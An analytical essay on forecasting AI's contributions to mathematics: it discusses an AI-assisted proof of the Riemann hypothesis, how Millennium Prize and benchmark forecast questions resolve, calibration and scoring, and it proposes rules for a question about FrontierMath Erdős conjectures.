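Public reactions can't replace a panel's ratings, because the people who comment are the ones with strong views. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objected that nobody understood the proof and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered the objection about certainty about three hours later. The objection about understanding still stands, but it should count toward the measure of human understanding, not significance, since the association itself called the hypothesis a long-standing guiding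 problem.

According to Torres, Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Torres's account is enough to call the proof joint work, but not to tell who had the main ideas.

The missing number of attempts matters most for forecasting. If Anthropic made this kind of effort on only one famous problem and solved it, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. If it tried 50 and solved one, the interval runs from about 0.05% to 11%.

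### Why a profile is safer than an index

A profile can summarise the records for one system by listing how many problems it attempted and solved at each tier, the cost and the amount of human help. A single index would also need weights, so someone would have to decide how many minor results equal a major one, how much credit a guided result deserves and how a theorem compares with a drug target. They would also have to guess every unknown entry.

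Suppose two systems attempt the same 200 open problems on the same budget. System A solves 40 minor problems and one major one, all without human help. System B solves 15 minor problems without help and four major ones with a mathematician's guidance. Counting a minor result as one point gives these totals:

| Value of a major result | Credit for guided results | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
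| 5 points | Full | 45 | 35 |
| 20 points | Full | 60 | 95 |
| 20 points | Half | 60 | 55 |

The lead passes from System A to System B and back to System A as the scoring changes, although the systems themselves stay the same. System B leads when a major result counts for more than 8.3 minor ones if guided results get full credit, or more than 25 if they get half credit.

The right weights depend on what the reader cares about, so more data on the two systems would not settle them. A company with a backlog of routine problems might prefer A, while a government watching for historic breakthroughs might prefer B. The tiers give only an order, so they can't settle the weights either. If one system leads on every measure, no weights are needed. Otherwise, an organisation that has to publish an index could include these break-even values.

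### The Millennium Prize forecast

A forecast question must also specify what counts, and its wording can matter as much as the probability. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The experts forecast when AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

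The Riemann proof came in November 2026, but it is unclear whether the question has resolved. The rules require a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, that AI solved one or gave humans substantial help in solving one. The help counts as substantial only if at least three of a panel of five specialists judge that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. Without a credible report, the question resolves to no.

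The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) describes the announcement that a proof "had been found and formally verified" as a moment of enormous historic significance. A generous reader could count this as the required report. But the institute also said the path to rigorous human understanding would be arduous, and it defended the "unhurried nature" of its evaluation.

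A stricter reader would count the problem as solved only when the prize is awarded. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires that at least two years pass after publication in a qualifying outlet and that mathematicians generally accept the proof. If such an outlet published the proof in mid-2027, the prize could follow in mid-2029 at the earliest. The original Poincaré conjecture was the only problem with a recognised solution when the panel answered, and its prize came more than seven years after the proof appeared. A similar delay would put this prize in 2034, so the forecast for 2030 could resolve to no even though the proof appeared in 2026.

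Dan Mayland, a co-author of the panel's report, is a superforecaster, meaning someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland gives 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% is so low mainly because of the two-year rule, so we can infer almost nothing from it about what Mayland expected of AI. Many panelists with low forecasts also cited the rule. The panel's median of 20% for 2030 was therefore probably lower than the chance these experts would have given to a correct proof by then.

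Other questions about the same milestone could resolve differently. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), on the forecasting website Metaculus, requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median prediction from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof would probably not qualify even after publication, because Alpöge guided the work. A second Metaculus question, by the user isinlor (2020), closes at the end of 2029 but resolves at the end of 2034, leaving five years for evaluation.

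OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution from September might satisfy some of these rules sooner, but Smithsonian Magazine describes a controversy over who deserves credit for it. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the day of the Riemann proof. A question writer would need to say in advance which solution counts.

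### What one event shows about calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Even if the Riemann proof counts as a yes, it doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated, because about one in five such events should happen.

The proof does provide some evidence about which forecasters to trust. The Brier score, a common penalty for errors, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1. An expert who gave 20% gets a penalty of 0.64, and one who gave 50% gets 0.25. The second expert considered the event 2.5 times as likely as the first did. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to have the better model of AI progress should now give the second a probability of about 71%.

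A test of calibration needs many events. If a well-calibrated panel gave 20% to each of 50 unrelated events, we would expect about ten to happen, and the chance of 16 or more happening would be only about 3%. One proof can settle the forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2040, so they are not three separate tests. Having 339 experts doesn't help either, because they all forecast the same event.

### A share of votes presented as a probability

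Another of the panel's questions drew criticism in November 2025. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and panelists had to predict what share of the panel would then say each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, they predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

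Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that rapid progress will get 30% of the panel's votes and lose. Another thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will choose it and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average share of 30%, but only the second thinks rapid progress could win. The institute had corrected the report by early December 2025, and it now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

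The critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours. Panelists who expected less had no separate option. A co-author of the report replied that "best matching" covered slower progress too, and that more scenarios would have made the survey longer. That defence is reasonable, but it means that a panelist who chose "slow" may have expected modest progress or none. Part of the scenario is also out of date. It left scientific breakthroughs almost entirely to human-run laboratories, which was no longer true of mathematics by late 2026.

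### Comparing types of question

| Type of question | Clarity | Delay | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named milestone | High if the rules specify the evidence | Days for a computer check, years for a prize | Fairly high, but companies can concentrate on famous problems |
| Nobel-level discovery | High for an actual prize, low for "worthy of a prize" | Often decades | High for an actual prize |
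| Grade of historical impact | Low | Decades | Low if forecasters also vote on the outcome |
| Count above a tier | High if the list and credit rules are fixed | Months | Moderate, since spending and release dates affect it |

Named milestones are easy to understand, but each gives only one yes-or-no result. A company can also spend heavily on a famous problem, so solving it may be weak evidence that AI can solve similar problems that nobody has singled out.

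The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed the best-known Nobel-based goal, the Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to build a highly autonomous AI system by 2050 that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. This works better as a goal for researchers than as a forecast question, because nobody is responsible for deciding which discoveries are worthy. An actual prize has a clear judge, but the science prizes go to people, and there is no Nobel prize in mathematics. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. Forecasters could disagree about whether to count that as a Nobel-level discovery by AI or credit the people who built the system.

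The statistician Nate Silver devised the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10 ("of the epoch"). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. Among people who had also answered in 2025, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

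These averages treat the levels as equally far apart, although the scale only ranks technologies. Panelists in the 2025 survey also disagreed about AI's current level. Some put it at 5 or 6, and others thought it had arguably reached 8. Two forecasters could therefore give ratings for 2040 that are two levels apart and still expect the same changes between now and then. The scale also covers all of AI's effects, so a rise could come from chatbots as easily as from science.

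Counting successes above a given tier avoids most of these problems. Questions about these counts resolve quickly and can distinguish three successes from thirty. Fixing the list and the attribution rules in advance stops later changes from moving the count. Extra attempts can still raise it, but this matters less if the question is explicitly about output.

### Which forecasts could be scored

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. These quantities had clear enough outcomes to compare:

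| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, on hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
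| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All five numbers can be published within months, but none measures the significance of a discovery. For discoveries, Todd had to rely on a milestone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of roughly Millennium Prize standard was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by December 2027. In October 2026, Todd thought AI seemed to have solved Navier–Stokes, but that formal validation could take several years. The forecasts were clearly too slow, but it is hard to say by how much with so few discoveries to score.

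Todd blames some of the forecasting errors on extrapolating benchmark scores on a linear scale, where equal gains in points count as equal progress. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can signal a large later one.

Even forecast questions about benchmarks need precise rules. LiveCodeBench Pro's problems change over time, for example, so a question about it should name the problem set. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on the benchmark's hard problems in 2026. Shortly after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set, well below the 53% that Todd gives for the end of 2025. One reader noted that the hard set had only 15 problems. If so, GPT-5.2 solved five, and each additional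 correct answer would add almost seven points.

### A model question

FrontierMath Erdős is a good basis for a question about discoveries, because its conjectures meet a high bar set in advance and Lean can check the answers. One could ask:

> How many of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures still unsolved on 31 December 2026 will AI solve, alone or with people, during 2027?

The rules would be as follows:

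1. The question uses the list and the Lean statements as archived on 31 December 2026. Later removals and changes of grade have no effect.
2. A solution is a complete proof or disproof of an archived statement. Its authors must publish the Lean version during 2027, and Lean's official checker and one independent checker must accept it by 31 March 2028.
3. A proof that exploits a mistake in the Lean statement does not count.
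4. A solution counts if AI contributed an essential idea or step. Three mathematicians, named in advance and with no financial ties to an AI company, decide this and any dispute about the other rules by majority vote.
5. The judges also publish a separate count of solutions that AI reached without human mathematical guidance.
6. If the authors have not described AI's part by 31 March 2028, the solution does not count.
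7. Each conjecture counts once.
8. The question resolves on 30 April 2028 and does not reopen.

Archiving the list prevents the kind of dispute that followed Epoch AI's removal of the hypergraph problem, and excludes solutions that were public before the question opened. Archiving the Lean statements lets everyone see exactly what a model must prove. A conjecture may still be mistranslated into Lean, so the judges can reject a proof that exploits the error.

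Requiring a Lean proof makes checking fast, but it may exclude some correct results, since translating a written proof into Lean can take over a million lines. This is acceptable because the question has to resolve on time. The extra three months are only for running the checkers on a finished proof. The rules don't require a journal to accept the result or other mathematicians to understand it, because the question is about output rather than how fast the field advances.

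The credit rule includes joint work, so a solution like Alpöge's would count. A forecaster who cares more about autonomy can use the separate count. Leaving out solutions with missing information means the judges don't have to guess what happened. This will miss some cases in which mathematicians used AI without saying so, but AI companies have a strong incentive to describe their own successes. Counting each conjecture once stops two companies from raising the total by publishing rival proofs of the same result.

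Attempts and spending are not limited, so forecasters must predict these too. Anyone who wants to forecast capability should write a second question about a controlled run with a fixed budget, such as the $300 per problem that Adamczewski and Bloom used.

Forecasters should give a median and a range, such as their 10th and 90th percentiles, because the count is very uncertain. People and AI systems solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, a quarter of them, in about two months. If 51 are left at the end of December and a quarter of the remaining conjectures are solved every two months, about 42 will be solved during 2027. If the October release accounted for most of the conjectures that current methods can solve, the count could be fewer than five.
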